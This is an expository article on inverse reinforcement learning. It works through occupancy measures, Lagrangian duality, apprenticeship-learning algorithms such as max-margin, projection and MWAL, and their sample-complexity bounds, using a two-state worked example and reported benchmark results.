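# Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Occupancy Matching and Lagrangian Duality

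## Rewards, policies and how often each state is visited

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the goals behind someone's behaviour from a record of that behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a cost, a number attached to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that keeps the total cost low. In IRL, the learner isn't given the cost. It has demonstrations by an expert, such as a human driver or the operator of a robot arm, and access to the environment, either through a known model or by trying things out. Much of the literature uses rewards, which an agent maximises, but a reward is only a cost with its sign reversed.

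Some methods look for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that visits each state and takes each action as often as the expert does in the long run. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) shows that this also yields a cost function, which is the Lagrange multiplier, or weight, on the constraint that the learner's frequencies equal the expert's. The result builds on older work in convex duality and the linear-programming view of sequential decisions.

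### Why infer a cost at all

Behavioural cloning instead copies the expert's behaviour without learning a cost. It treats each demonstrated state as an input and the expert's action as the label, then fits a policy by supervised learning, without using the environment's dynamics. Most early work on learning from demonstration was of this kind, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) noted in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

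Abbeel and Ng used driving to argue for learning the reward. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Both men could drive, but neither believed he could write down the weights, and showing someone how to drive is much easier. They also argued that the reward is the natural thing to learn because reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the inverse problem its standard form in 2000, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their two motives. One was to supply a reward for building an agent that behaves well in some domain. The other was scientific, since the reward is itself the finding if reinforcement learning is a model of how people and animals learn.

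The practical reason to learn a reward, rather than copy the expert's behaviour, is that the reward can transfer to new situations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives the example of an expert who demonstrates routes across a city. Copying those routes helps at the junctions the expert passed through, but learning a cost for each type of road lets a planner find a route to somewhere the expert never went. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, cites route-choice models that predict trips to unseen destinations, and an industrial system that does inverse planning on road graphs with hundreds of millions of states. The fitting procedure does not guarantee that a reward will transfer. According to the same review, it transfers only if it captures a stable preference, and not congestion or some peculiarity of one city.

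Ho and Ermon questioned whether learning a cost function is worthwhile when the goal is imitation. They pointed out that many IRL algorithms are judged on the policies they yield, and that a cost function explains the expert's behavior without directly specifying how the learner should act. They did grant IRL one advantage over cloning. A cost function ranks whole trajectories, so a small mistake at one step does not carry the learner into unfamiliar states where it makes larger ones. Cloning tends to need a lot of data because its errors can compound in this way.

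### Many costs fit the same expert

The inverse problem has too many answers. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the expert always takes the action labelled $a_1$, let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, let $R$ list the reward in each state, and let $\gamma$, a number below 1, be the factor by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward. The expert is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

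$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The vector $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the long-run value of each state under the expert's policy. So the condition requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would reach. Any constant reward, including $R = 0$, satisfies this with equality. Every policy is then equally good, so the expert's policy is trivially optimal.

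Ng and Russell used what they called heuristics to choose among the rewards that pass the test. They chose one that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives as widely as possible, which a linear program can find efficiently. Parr (2024) describes this method in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* as maximising the gap between the expert's action and the others, while bounding the reward and penalising its size. This rules out the zero reward, but it gives no reason to think that the expert's actual reward is the one with the widest gap.

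Russell observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Some recent work therefore keeps the whole feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) restrict this set to non-negative rewards that sum to one. This excludes the zero reward but not the constant reward, which they need further techniques to remove.

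### Counting visits

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$, and a cost $c(s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to each action in each state. In the inverse problem, the learner has every part of the MDP except $c$, though in many applications it can only sample from $P$.

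The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. If $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, then

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[q_0(s,a) + \gamma\,q_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 q_2(s,a) + \cdots\big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to one. If the run ended with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ would be the probability that the agent's last action was $a$, taken in state $s$. Many papers, including Ho and Ermon's, leave the factor out, so their occupancies are expected discounted visit counts and sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

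A world with two states, A and B, illustrates this numerically. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other state, and its moves always succeed. It starts in A, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$. The expert switches out of A with probability 3/4 and stays in B with probability 3/4. The uniform policy, included for comparison, chooses each action with probability 1/2 in both states.

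| State and action | Expert | Uniform policy |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 5/32 | 12/32 |
| A, switch | 15/32 | 12/32 |
| B, stay | 9/32 | 4/32 |
| B, switch | 3/32 | 4/32 |

Both policies spend most of their discounted time in A because they start there and later steps are heavily discounted. The expert leaves A sooner, so its share of discounted time there is 20/32, compared with 24/32 for the other policy.

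Occupancies are useful first of all because they make expected cost a weighted sum. A policy's expected discounted cost, scaled by the same factor $1-\gamma$, is

$$\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

which is linear in $\rho_\pi$. The policy enters only through its occupancies. If every step in A costs 1 and every step in B is free, the expert's expected cost is 20/32 and the uniform policy's is 24/32, with no need to simulate anything.

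Not every table of four non-negative numbers that sum to one is the occupancy measure of some policy. An agent cannot spend time in B without first having switched out of A. To find the exact restriction, add up the definition of $\rho_\pi$ over actions, which gives the discounted frequency of being in state $s$, and split off the first step. At time 0 the agent is in $s$ with probability $p_0(s)$. At any later time it must have arrived from some pair $(s',a')$ one step earlier, and that one step of delay costs a factor $\gamma$. Hence

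$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\,\rho(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Together with $\rho \ge 0$, these are the Bellman flow constraints. They require the time spent in each state to equal what the start distribution supplies plus what flows in. Summing the equations over all states forces $\rho$ to sum to one, so no separate normalisation constraint is needed.

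For the expert at state A, the left side is 5/32 + 15/32 = 20/32. On the right, the start contributes 1/2, or 16/32. The two pairs that lead into A, staying in A and switching out of B, contribute half of 5/32 + 3/32, or 4/32, so the right side is also 20/32.

### From occupancies back to a policy

The derivation shows that every policy's occupancies satisfy the flow constraints. The converse also holds, and the rest of the theory depends on it. Any $\rho$ that satisfies the constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy

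$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}.$$

In the example, the expert's probability of switching from A is (15/32)/(20/32) = 3/4, and its probability of staying in B is (9/32)/(12/32) = 3/4, as expected.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, gave a short and direct proof of a fact that the literature on decision processes already contained. They fix a policy $\pi$ and write down a stricter set of flow equations, one for each state-action pair. In normalised form these are

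$$\rho(s,a) = \pi(a|s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\,\rho(s',a')\Big].$$

The same time-shift argument shows that the occupancy measure of $\pi$ solves this system. It is also the only solution. Moving the unknowns to one side gives a square matrix, the identity minus $\gamma$ times a matrix whose columns each sum to one. Since $\gamma < 1$, the diagonal entry in each column exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries, so the matrix is invertible. For any $\rho$ that satisfies the ordinary flow constraints, if $\pi$ is defined by the ratio above, the bracket equals $\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')$ and $\rho$ solves the stricter system for that $\pi$. Since the system has only one solution, $\rho$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$.

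The ratio is undefined in a state with zero occupancy. Ho and Ermon describe the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures as one-to-one without qualification, whereas Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, limit it to states that the agent can reach from the start. The narrower statement is safer, because a policy that always stays in A has occupancies (1, 0, 0, 0), in the order of the table, whatever it would have done in B.

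Behavioural cloning and occupancy matching therefore agree when data are unlimited and the policy class can represent any policy. Cloning recovers the expert's action probabilities in every state the expert visits, and these probabilities and the occupancies determine each other. The two methods differ when demonstrations are few or the learner has to approximate.

### Why the change of variables matters

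Expected cost is not a convex function of the policy. Suppose staying in B has cost −1 (a reward of 1) and every other state-action pair has cost 0. The policy "stay in A, switch in B" never leaves A, so its expected cost is 0. The policy "switch in A, stay in B" has occupancy 1/2 on staying in B, so its expected cost is −1/2. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state gives the uniform policy, which has occupancy 4/32 on staying in B (see the table) and therefore an expected cost of −1/8. If expected cost were convex, this value could be at most −1/4, the average of the other two policies' expected costs. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) contains a similar counterexample, also in a small deterministic MDP.

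A better way to average two policies, used by Abbeel and Ng, is to toss a coin once at the start and follow the chosen policy from then on. The occupancies then average, here to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), and so does the cost, to exactly −1/4. Syed and colleagues showed that an ordinary policy, which doesn't need to remember the coin toss, can produce the same occupancies. The averaged occupancies still satisfy the flow constraints, because those are linear, so the ratio formula turns them into an ordinary policy. In this case, that policy switches from A with probability 1/3. It always stays in B, because under the coin toss only an agent following the second policy can be there.

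In terms of occupancies, the set of available choices is convex and the cost is linear. Minimising a known cost becomes a linear program. Belomestny and colleagues call this the "hidden convexity" of the MDP.

The convexity gained by working with occupancies helps little in ordinary planning. Value iteration finds an optimal policy without it, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that when the policy is a full table of probabilities, any point where the gradient vanishes is close to optimal, up to a factor measuring how well the starting distribution covers the states that matter. Convexity is more useful when the cost is also unknown. The inverse problem then minimises over behaviour and maximises over costs, and the theorems that allow the order of the two to be swapped require convexity. In practice the benefit is limited, because an occupancy table has an entry for every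 state-action pair, which is too many to store when the states are camera images, and the expected cost of a neural network policy is not convex in the network's weights.

The geometry also shows the problem with requiring a cost that makes the expert exactly optimal. The two-state world has four unknowns and two flow equations, and its achievable occupancies form a triangle. The corners are "always stay" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "switch once, then stay" at (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) and "always switch" at (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3). The expert lies strictly inside the triangle, as a blend of these three with weights 5/32, 18/32 and 9/32. Unless a linear cost is constant over the triangle, it reaches its minimum only at a corner or along an edge. So the only costs that make this expert optimal are constant over the triangle, and they make all policies equally good.

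Zero is one of these, and there are less obvious ones. Take costs of 1, 2, 0 and −1 in the order of the table. The expert's expected cost is (5 + 30 + 0 − 3)/32 = 1. The uniform policy's is (12 + 24 + 0 − 4)/32, which is also 1. Every other policy pays 1 as well, because the weighted sum is just twice the flow equation at A, rearranged. (Costs of this form come back in the question of which rewards are equivalent.)

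One solution is to allow the expert some error, as Kim and colleagues do. With a cost of −1 on staying in B, the best policy achieves −16/32 and the expert −9/32, so this cost explains the expert's behaviour if we allow an error of 7/32. The other solution is to redefine "optimal" so that an optimal agent may randomise. This approach uses a measure of randomness and Lagrange multipliers.

### Multipliers, saddle points and two definitions

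Consider the problem of minimising $x^2$ subject to $x = 1$. The answer is plainly 1. The Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a charge for breaking it:

$$L(x,\nu) = x^2 + \nu(x - 1).$$

The variable $\nu$ is the multiplier. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to make $L$ small and another chooses $\nu$ to make it large. If the first player must commit first, any $x$ other than 1 lets the second player make $L$ as large as it likes. The first player therefore chooses $x = 1$, which gives $L = 1$. This order of play reproduces the original problem, called the primal.

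If the second player chooses $\nu$ first, the first player's best reply is $x = -\nu/2$, which gives a value of $-\nu^2/4 - \nu$. This is the dual function, and the dual problem is to maximise it. The maximum is again 1, at $\nu = -2$.

Moving second never leaves a player worse off, so the dual value is at most the primal value in any problem. This is called weak duality. Strong duality means that the two values are equal, as they are here. It can fail, but it usually holds for convex problems. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, gives a sufficient test called Slater's condition. When all the constraints are linear, the condition requires little more than that some point satisfies them all.

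The pair $x = 1$, $\nu = -2$ is a saddle point, meaning that neither player gains by changing only their own variable. When $\nu = -2$, $L$ equals $(x-1)^2 + 1$, which is smallest at $x = 1$, and when $x = 1$, $L$ does not depend on $\nu$. By the saddle point theorem in notes on duality from the University of Washington, the first coordinate of any saddle point solves the primal problem, the second solves the dual, and the two optimal values are equal.

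The multiplier is also, up to sign, the rate at which the optimal value changes as the constraint shifts. If the constraint becomes $x = 1 + v$ for some small $v$, the optimal value becomes $(1+v)^2$, which rises at rate 2 at $v = 0$, and 2 is $-\nu$. Requiring $\rho(s,a)$ to equal the expert's occupancy at every state-action pair would give one multiplier per pair, so the multipliers together would have the same form as a cost function, which assigns a number to each pair.

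In the toy problem, knowing $\nu = -2$ is enough to recover $x = 1$, because $x^2$ curves upwards and the minimum is unique. A linear objective offers no such luxury. With a level cost on the triangle, every point is a minimiser and the price says nothing about which one the expert chose. IRL methods supply the missing curvature with causal entropy, the expected discounted randomness of a policy's action choices given the states it reaches. Write $\rho(s)$ for the share of discounted time spent in state $s$, and let $\pi$ be the policy that the ratio formula recovers from $\rho$. Then

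$$H(\rho) = \sum_s \rho(s)\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(a|s)}\Big].$$

The bracket measures how random the policy's choice is in state $s$, and it is zero when the policy always takes the same action there. In the two-state world, $H$ is log 2 (about 0.69) for the uniform policy and about 0.56 for the expert. Ho and Ermon proved that $H$ is strictly concave in $\rho$, so subtracting it from a linear cost gives an objective with a single minimiser.

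The other definition concerns penalties on costs. Since too many costs fit any expert, a method may attach a convex penalty $\psi(c)$ to each cost function, called a cost regulariser, to steer the choice among them. The convex conjugate of $\psi$ is

$$\psi^*(x) = \sup_y \big( x \cdot y - \psi(y) \big),$$

the largest amount by which the product $x \cdot y$ can exceed the penalty on $y$. In IRL $y$ is a cost function and $x$ is the difference between the learner's occupancies and the expert's. The product is then the learner's excess cost over the expert, and $\psi^*$ is the worst such excess that any cost can produce once its penalty is paid.

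## Apprenticeship learning: matching features in a two-player game

Apprenticeship learning looks for a policy that does at least about as well as the expert under every cost in a given class. For example, someone who wants a car to drive well may not need to know which cost the human driver had in mind, as long as the car does well under it. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 how to find such a policy without identifying the cost, provided that the cost is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows.

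### Feature expectations

A feature is a number that describes a state, for instance 1 if the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise. Let $\phi(s)$ list $k$ features, each between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is $w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, so the cost is $-w^*\cdot\phi(s)$. The learner doesn't know the weights $w^*$, only that their absolute values add up to at most one. The feature expectations of a policy are

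$$\mu(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s).$$

The feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ are linear in the occupancies, and the policy's expected reward is $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected reward for any weights. The original paper defines feature expectations as discounted totals, without the factor $1-\gamma$. The tolerances $\varepsilon$ in the bounds below are in those larger units, and multiplying them by $1-\gamma$ gives the tolerances per step.

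Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives, for every $w$ in the class,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The last step holds because the Euclidean length of $w$ is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The bound holds for every allowed $w$, including the true weights $w^*$. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still teaches this argument as the answer to reward ambiguity, because the learner can match features without identifying $w^*$.

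Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tightened the inequality. If the absolute values of the reward weights sum to one, the worst reward puts all its weight on the feature with the largest mismatch, so that mismatch bounds the gap. In the two-state world, take one indicator feature for each state. The expert's feature expectations are (0.625, 0.375), and those of "always stay" are (1, 0). The Euclidean distance between them is about 0.53, but the gap between the two policies is at most 0.375 for any reward in the class.

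### Closing the distance

Abbeel and Ng gave two algorithms. The max-margin method runs as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most one, under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin $t$.
3. Stop if $t \le \varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi$, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

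Step 2 is a guess at the expert's reward. It is equivalent to separating one labelled point from several others with a support vector machine, so any quadratic-programming solver can handle it. When the algorithm stops, for every $w$ in the class, some policy on the list scores no more than $\varepsilon$ below the expert, but which policy does so depends on $w$. A designer can inspect the list and choose one, or a final quadratic program can find the mixture of policies (run, as before, by picking one policy at random at the start) that comes closest to the expert.

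The projection method needs no such solver. It keeps one point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of the current mixture. In each round, it sets $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, computes the optimal policy for the reward with weights $w$, and moves $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest $\mu_E$ on the line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's feature expectations.

In the two-state world, start from "always stay", so $\bar\mu = (1, 0)$. The weights are $(-0.375, 0.375)$, which penalise time in A and reward time in B. The best response is "switch once, then stay", with feature expectations (0.5, 0.5). The nearest point to the expert lies three quarters of the way along the line, at

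$$\tfrac14(1,\,0) + \tfrac34(0.5,\,0.5) = (0.625,\,0.375).$$

After one step, the mixture matches the expert's features exactly but behaves differently. Its occupancies are (1/4, 3/8, 3/8, 0), which the ratio formula turns into a stationary policy that switches from A with probability 0.6 and never leaves B. The expert switches from A with probability 0.75 and leaves B with probability 0.25.

Many other policies match too. The one at the far end of the range always switches out of A and leaves B with probability 2/3. All of these policies have the same expectations for the two features, so which one the learner gets depends on where it started. Maximum-entropy methods instead choose the most random policy that matches. The inferred reward is no more informative, because $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$ is zero after the successful step. Abbeel and Ng stated explicitly that their guarantee concerns performance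 and that the algorithm need not recover the expert's reward.

### How many rounds it takes

Both methods stop within

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The proof rests on one observation. The expert's own policy is available in every round, so the best response to $w$ must score at least as well as the expert under $w$. It therefore lies at least as far as the expert in the direction $\mu_E - \bar\mu$, and the line drawn to it passes closer to the expert than $\bar\mu$ does. At distance $d$, each round multiplies the distance by at most $\sqrt{k/(k+(1-\gamma)^2d^2)}$. That factor creeps towards one as $d$ shrinks, which is why the last stretch is slow.

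In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) recognised the projection method as Frank and Wolfe's 1956 algorithm, which minimises a nonlinear function over a convex set by repeatedly minimising a linear approximation to it. Here the function is the squared distance to the expert's feature expectations, and the set is the polytope of achievable feature expectations. Projecting onto this polytope directly is impractical because it can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies. The projection method avoids this by minimising linear functions over the polytope, which only requires solving MDPs with known rewards. Standard results for Frank-Wolfe then remove the logarithm from the bound.

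They also add "away steps" to the algorithm, which take weight away from policies that entered the mixture early and no longer help. The error then shrinks geometrically, so the number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The rate depends on a geometric constant of the polytope that nobody had bounded in terms of the MDP, so the theorem can't be used to predict how many rounds a given problem needs. In their tests on a 5 by 5 gridworld and a driving simulator, the algorithm was clearly faster with away steps.

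*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) places the max-margin method in the same family. The max-margin method re-optimises all the mixture weights in every round, which gives it a better theoretical rate than the projection method. The paper adds that the 2004 experiments showed this advantage, but Abbeel and Ng reported similar speeds for the two methods, with projection slightly ahead.

### The gridworld and the driving simulator

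Those experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one indicator feature each. Moves failed 30% of the time, sending the agent in a random direction, and the discount factor was 0.99. Each region had a 10% chance of having a positive reward, and the expert followed the optimal policy.

When the learner estimated the expert's feature expectations from sampled trajectories, it needed only a few to come close to the expert's performance. Copying the expert's action in states that appeared in the trajectories, and acting at random elsewhere, took far more. Two policies with fixed action probabilities in each region did better than copying when there were few trajectories, but they never matched the expert because no policy of that form can. Telling the learner which regions had non-zero rewards reduced the number of trajectories it needed. These results somewhat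 overstate the method's performance, since Abbeel and Ng scored the best policy on the returned list, and identifying that policy requires the true reward.

The theory is much more pessimistic. It asks for

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories to guarantee the result with probability $1-\delta$. For this gridworld, with a tolerance of 0.01 per step and $\delta = 0.05$, that comes to about ten million.

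In the driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The learner recognisably reproduced all five, but not always closely. The "nasty" driver, who tried to hit other cars, spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32% there. The learned weights mostly made sense, with a negative weight on collisions when the driver avoided them. But for a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, the collision weight was slightly positive.

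### A game the apprentice cannot lose

An apprentice that matches the expert's features does about as well as the expert. Syed and Schapire (2007) pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that it also does "almost as badly", so if the expert drives into other cars, the apprentice will too. They proposed instead maximising the apprentice's advantage over the expert under the least favourable reward.

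Their setup changes the weights. Features may now lie between −1 and 1, but the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. The designer therefore has to know the sign of each feature, so that more of it is never worse. The apprentice chooses a mixture of policies $\psi$ and an adversary chooses $w$, which gives a zero-sum game with value

$$v^* = \max_\psi \min_w \big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\,\big].$$

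The value $v^*$ is at least 0, even though the apprentice commits to a mixture before the adversary picks the reward. The objective is linear in each player's choice, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value is the same if the adversary goes first. The apprentice then faces a known reward, and every MDP with a known reward has a deterministic optimal policy, which does at least as well as the expert for any $w$.

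The game has one row for each feature and one column for each deterministic policy, far too many columns to write down. Syed and Schapire solved it with multiplicative weights, in an algorithm they called MWAL. It starts with equal weights on all the features. In each of $T$ rounds, it computes the optimal policy for the current weighted reward and then updates the weight $W(i)$ of each feature by

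$$W(i) \leftarrow W(i)\,\beta^{\,g_i}, \qquad g_i = \frac{(1-\gamma)\big(\mu(i)-\mu_E(i)\big)+2}{4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T}}.$$

Here $\mu(i)$ and $\mu_E(i)$ are discounted totals, and the constants only keep $g_i$ between 0 and 1. Since $\beta$ is less than one, a feature loses more weight the further the apprentice is ahead of the expert on it, so the features on which the apprentice lags come to dominate the next reward. The algorithm outputs the mixture that gives all $T$ policies equal probability.

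With the two state indicators as features again, equal weights give every policy the same return, so suppose the solver returns "always stay". The exponents are then 0.594 for A and 0.406 for B, so B now has the larger weight, and the best response is "switch once, then stay". That policy adds 0.469 to A's exponent and 0.531 to B's. After three rounds, both exponents total exactly 2 and the weights are equal again. The four policies played so far form the mixture (1/4, 3/4), the same one the projection method found. The adversary's weights stay close to (1/2, 1/2), a constant reward under which all policies are equally good. This agrees with the geometry of the occupancy triangle, where no other reward makes this expert optimal.

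MWAL's guarantee is one-sided. Writing $V$ for expected total reward under the true weights, Syed and Schapire proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$V(\psi) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon,$$

provided that

$$T \ge \frac{9\ln k}{2(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}, \qquad m \ge \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The quantity $\varepsilon'$ is at most a third of $\varepsilon$, and less if the solver, the feature estimates or the features themselves are inexact.

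The number of rounds now grows with $\ln k$ instead of $k\ln k$. Working through the two proofs with $\gamma = 0.9$, a total error of 3 and an exact solver gives these counts:

| Features | Projection method, rounds | MWAL, rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,700 | 1,040 |
| 100 | 37,000 | 2,070 |
| 1,000 | 476,000 | 3,110 |

The difference hardly matters with ten features, but with a thousand it determines whether the method is usable, at least in theory. The ranking reverses when high accuracy is needed, because, as Zahavy and colleagues point out, methods of MWAL's type cannot do better than $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, while away steps need only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Syed, Bowling and Schapire later replaced the rounds with a single linear program.

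### Beating the expert

When $v^*$ is positive, the apprentice does better than the expert under every reward the designer considers possible. Suppose the designer of the two-state world knows that time in A is bad and time in B is good. The features are then minus the indicator of A and plus the indicator of B. "Switch once, then stay" beats the expert on both features by 0.125 per step, so the apprentice should play it. With the original indicators, no policy could beat the expert on both, because any time gained in one state was lost in the other.

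Syed and Schapire tested the idea in a driving game with three features whose signs were obvious: speed, staying on the road and not colliding. A fast but careless expert had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection method had the same collision rate, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. MWAL could not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions, because the adversary might have put all the weight on speed. A second expert drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road. The projection method copied this too, while MWAL drove at medium speed without colliding.

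The improvement comes from the designer's knowledge of the signs. In a third run, MWAL had no expert and maximised its worst-case reward. The result matched the run with the bad expert on all three reported measures, so the bad expert's demonstration had no visible effect. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. Any departure from the expert is then bad under some permitted reward, so the value of the game falls to zero and MWAL goes back to imitating the expert.

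### The bounds against practice

For ten features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon' = 1$, the formulas give about 1,040 rounds, each of which requires solving an MDP, and 1,200 expert trajectories. The guarantee is loose for so many demonstrations, since the apprentice may still fall short of the expert by as much as 3 when total rewards range from −10 to 10.

Brown and Niekum measured how loose the 2007 bound is. On 200 random 9 by 9 gridworlds with eight features and the same discount factor, they inverted the bound to compute the maximum loss it allows for a given number of demonstrations. The limit was 143 with one demonstration and 48 with nine. No policy in these worlds can lose more than 20, so both limits hold for any policy. Their own method samples plausible rewards given the demonstrations and reports a high quantile of the loss. With one demonstration, that quantile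 was 0.94. The 2007 bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the same value.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) made a similar comparison in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measuring loss as a fraction of the gap between the optimal policy and a random one. To certify a loss of 0.1 on their gridworlds, the 2004 bound requires 1.6 million demonstrations and the 2007 bound requires 3.7 million. The newer bound is worse there because splitting the error into thirds multiplies the required number of demonstrations by nine, which outweighs the reduction by a factor of $k$ when there are only four features. Trinh and colleagues call both bounds "highly impractical". Their Bayesian bounds came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

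Unlike the older bounds, the Bayesian bounds assume a prior over rewards and a model of how the expert makes mistakes. When Brown and Niekum assumed the expert was more reliable than it was, their bounds often understated the loss.

A second experiment by Brown and Niekum worries me less for its statistics than for what it implies about imperfect matches.

The demonstration showed a car that changed lanes at random and never hit anything. Ranking policies by their largest feature mismatch with the demonstration placed one that rammed other cars above a safe one that stayed in the right-hand lane. Collisions are rare, while the car is always in some lane, so the difference in lane use outweighed the difference in collisions. A policy that matches every feature exactly performs as well as the demonstration under any weighting of the features, but one that matches approximately can still differ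 on the features that matter most.

### Rewards outside the features

All of these guarantees assume that the features can express the true reward. If the features only approximate it, Syed and Schapire add $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ to the error bound, where $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest misfit in any state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a misfit of 0.1 adds 2. Abbeel and Ng also described the loss as growing in proportion to the misfit.

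The misfit may also make up the whole reward. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives the example of a corridor of five cells whose rewards rise from negative at the left end to positive at the right. The learner sees only whether it is in the central cell. The expert walks right and stays there. A policy that walks left and stays there has the same feature expectations under the learner's features but the opposite true reward, so more demonstrations of the expert's behaviour can't help.

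Haug and colleagues measure the danger by the "teaching risk", which is the length of the part of $w^*$, normalized to length one, that the learner's features do not capture. Even if the learner matches the expert perfectly on its own features, the loss can be as large as the teaching risk times the distance between the two policies' full feature expectations. In the corridor, the teaching risk has its maximum value of 1.

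The same problem arises in the two-state world. Suppose the true cost is 1 for each switch, which the state indicators cannot express. The expert's average cost is 0.5625 per step, while the matching policy found above averages 0.375 and the one at the other end of the range averages 0.875. Adding a feature for every state-action pair would remove the problem, because only the expert's own occupancies would then match, but $k$ would equal the number of state-action pairs.

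### Successor feature matching

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) builds on these methods but learns its features from data. It uses the same reward weights as the projection method, the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. Among all weight vectors of a given length, this one gives the largest difference in expected return between the expert and the learner, so the adversary's choice can be computed with a formula instead of by training a second network.

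The learner uses successor features, the discounted feature totals that a policy will collect after taking a given action in a given state. A neural network learns to predict them from stored experience, and their product with the weights gives the value of each action. The policy then takes a small gradient step towards better actions, whereas older algorithms solved a whole MDP at this stage. After that step, the algorithm recomputes the weights. Because the features describe only states, the method doesn't need to know the expert's actions and could in principle use video or motion-capture data.

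Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, with one demonstration per task and ten random seeds. Its mean normalised return was 16% above its competitors'. The table compares its raw returns on six of the tasks with those of the best of three adversarial methods that also learn only from states, and with those of behavioural cloning, which learns from actions as well.

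| Task | Successor feature matching | Best adversarial method | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped jump | 799 | 506 | 151 |
| Quadruped run | 672 | 434 | 52 |
| Walker walk | 917 | 793 | 35 |
| Quadruped walk | 760 | 845 | 119 |
| Walker flip | 857 | 914 | 40 |
| Cheetah run | 649 | 782 | 77 |

It led on six of the ten tasks, with its largest gains on the quadruped. It also depended less on the underlying reinforcement-learning algorithm. With a weaker one, its return on quadruped run was still 706, while the returns of two adversarial methods fell from 434 to 107 and from 289 to 94.

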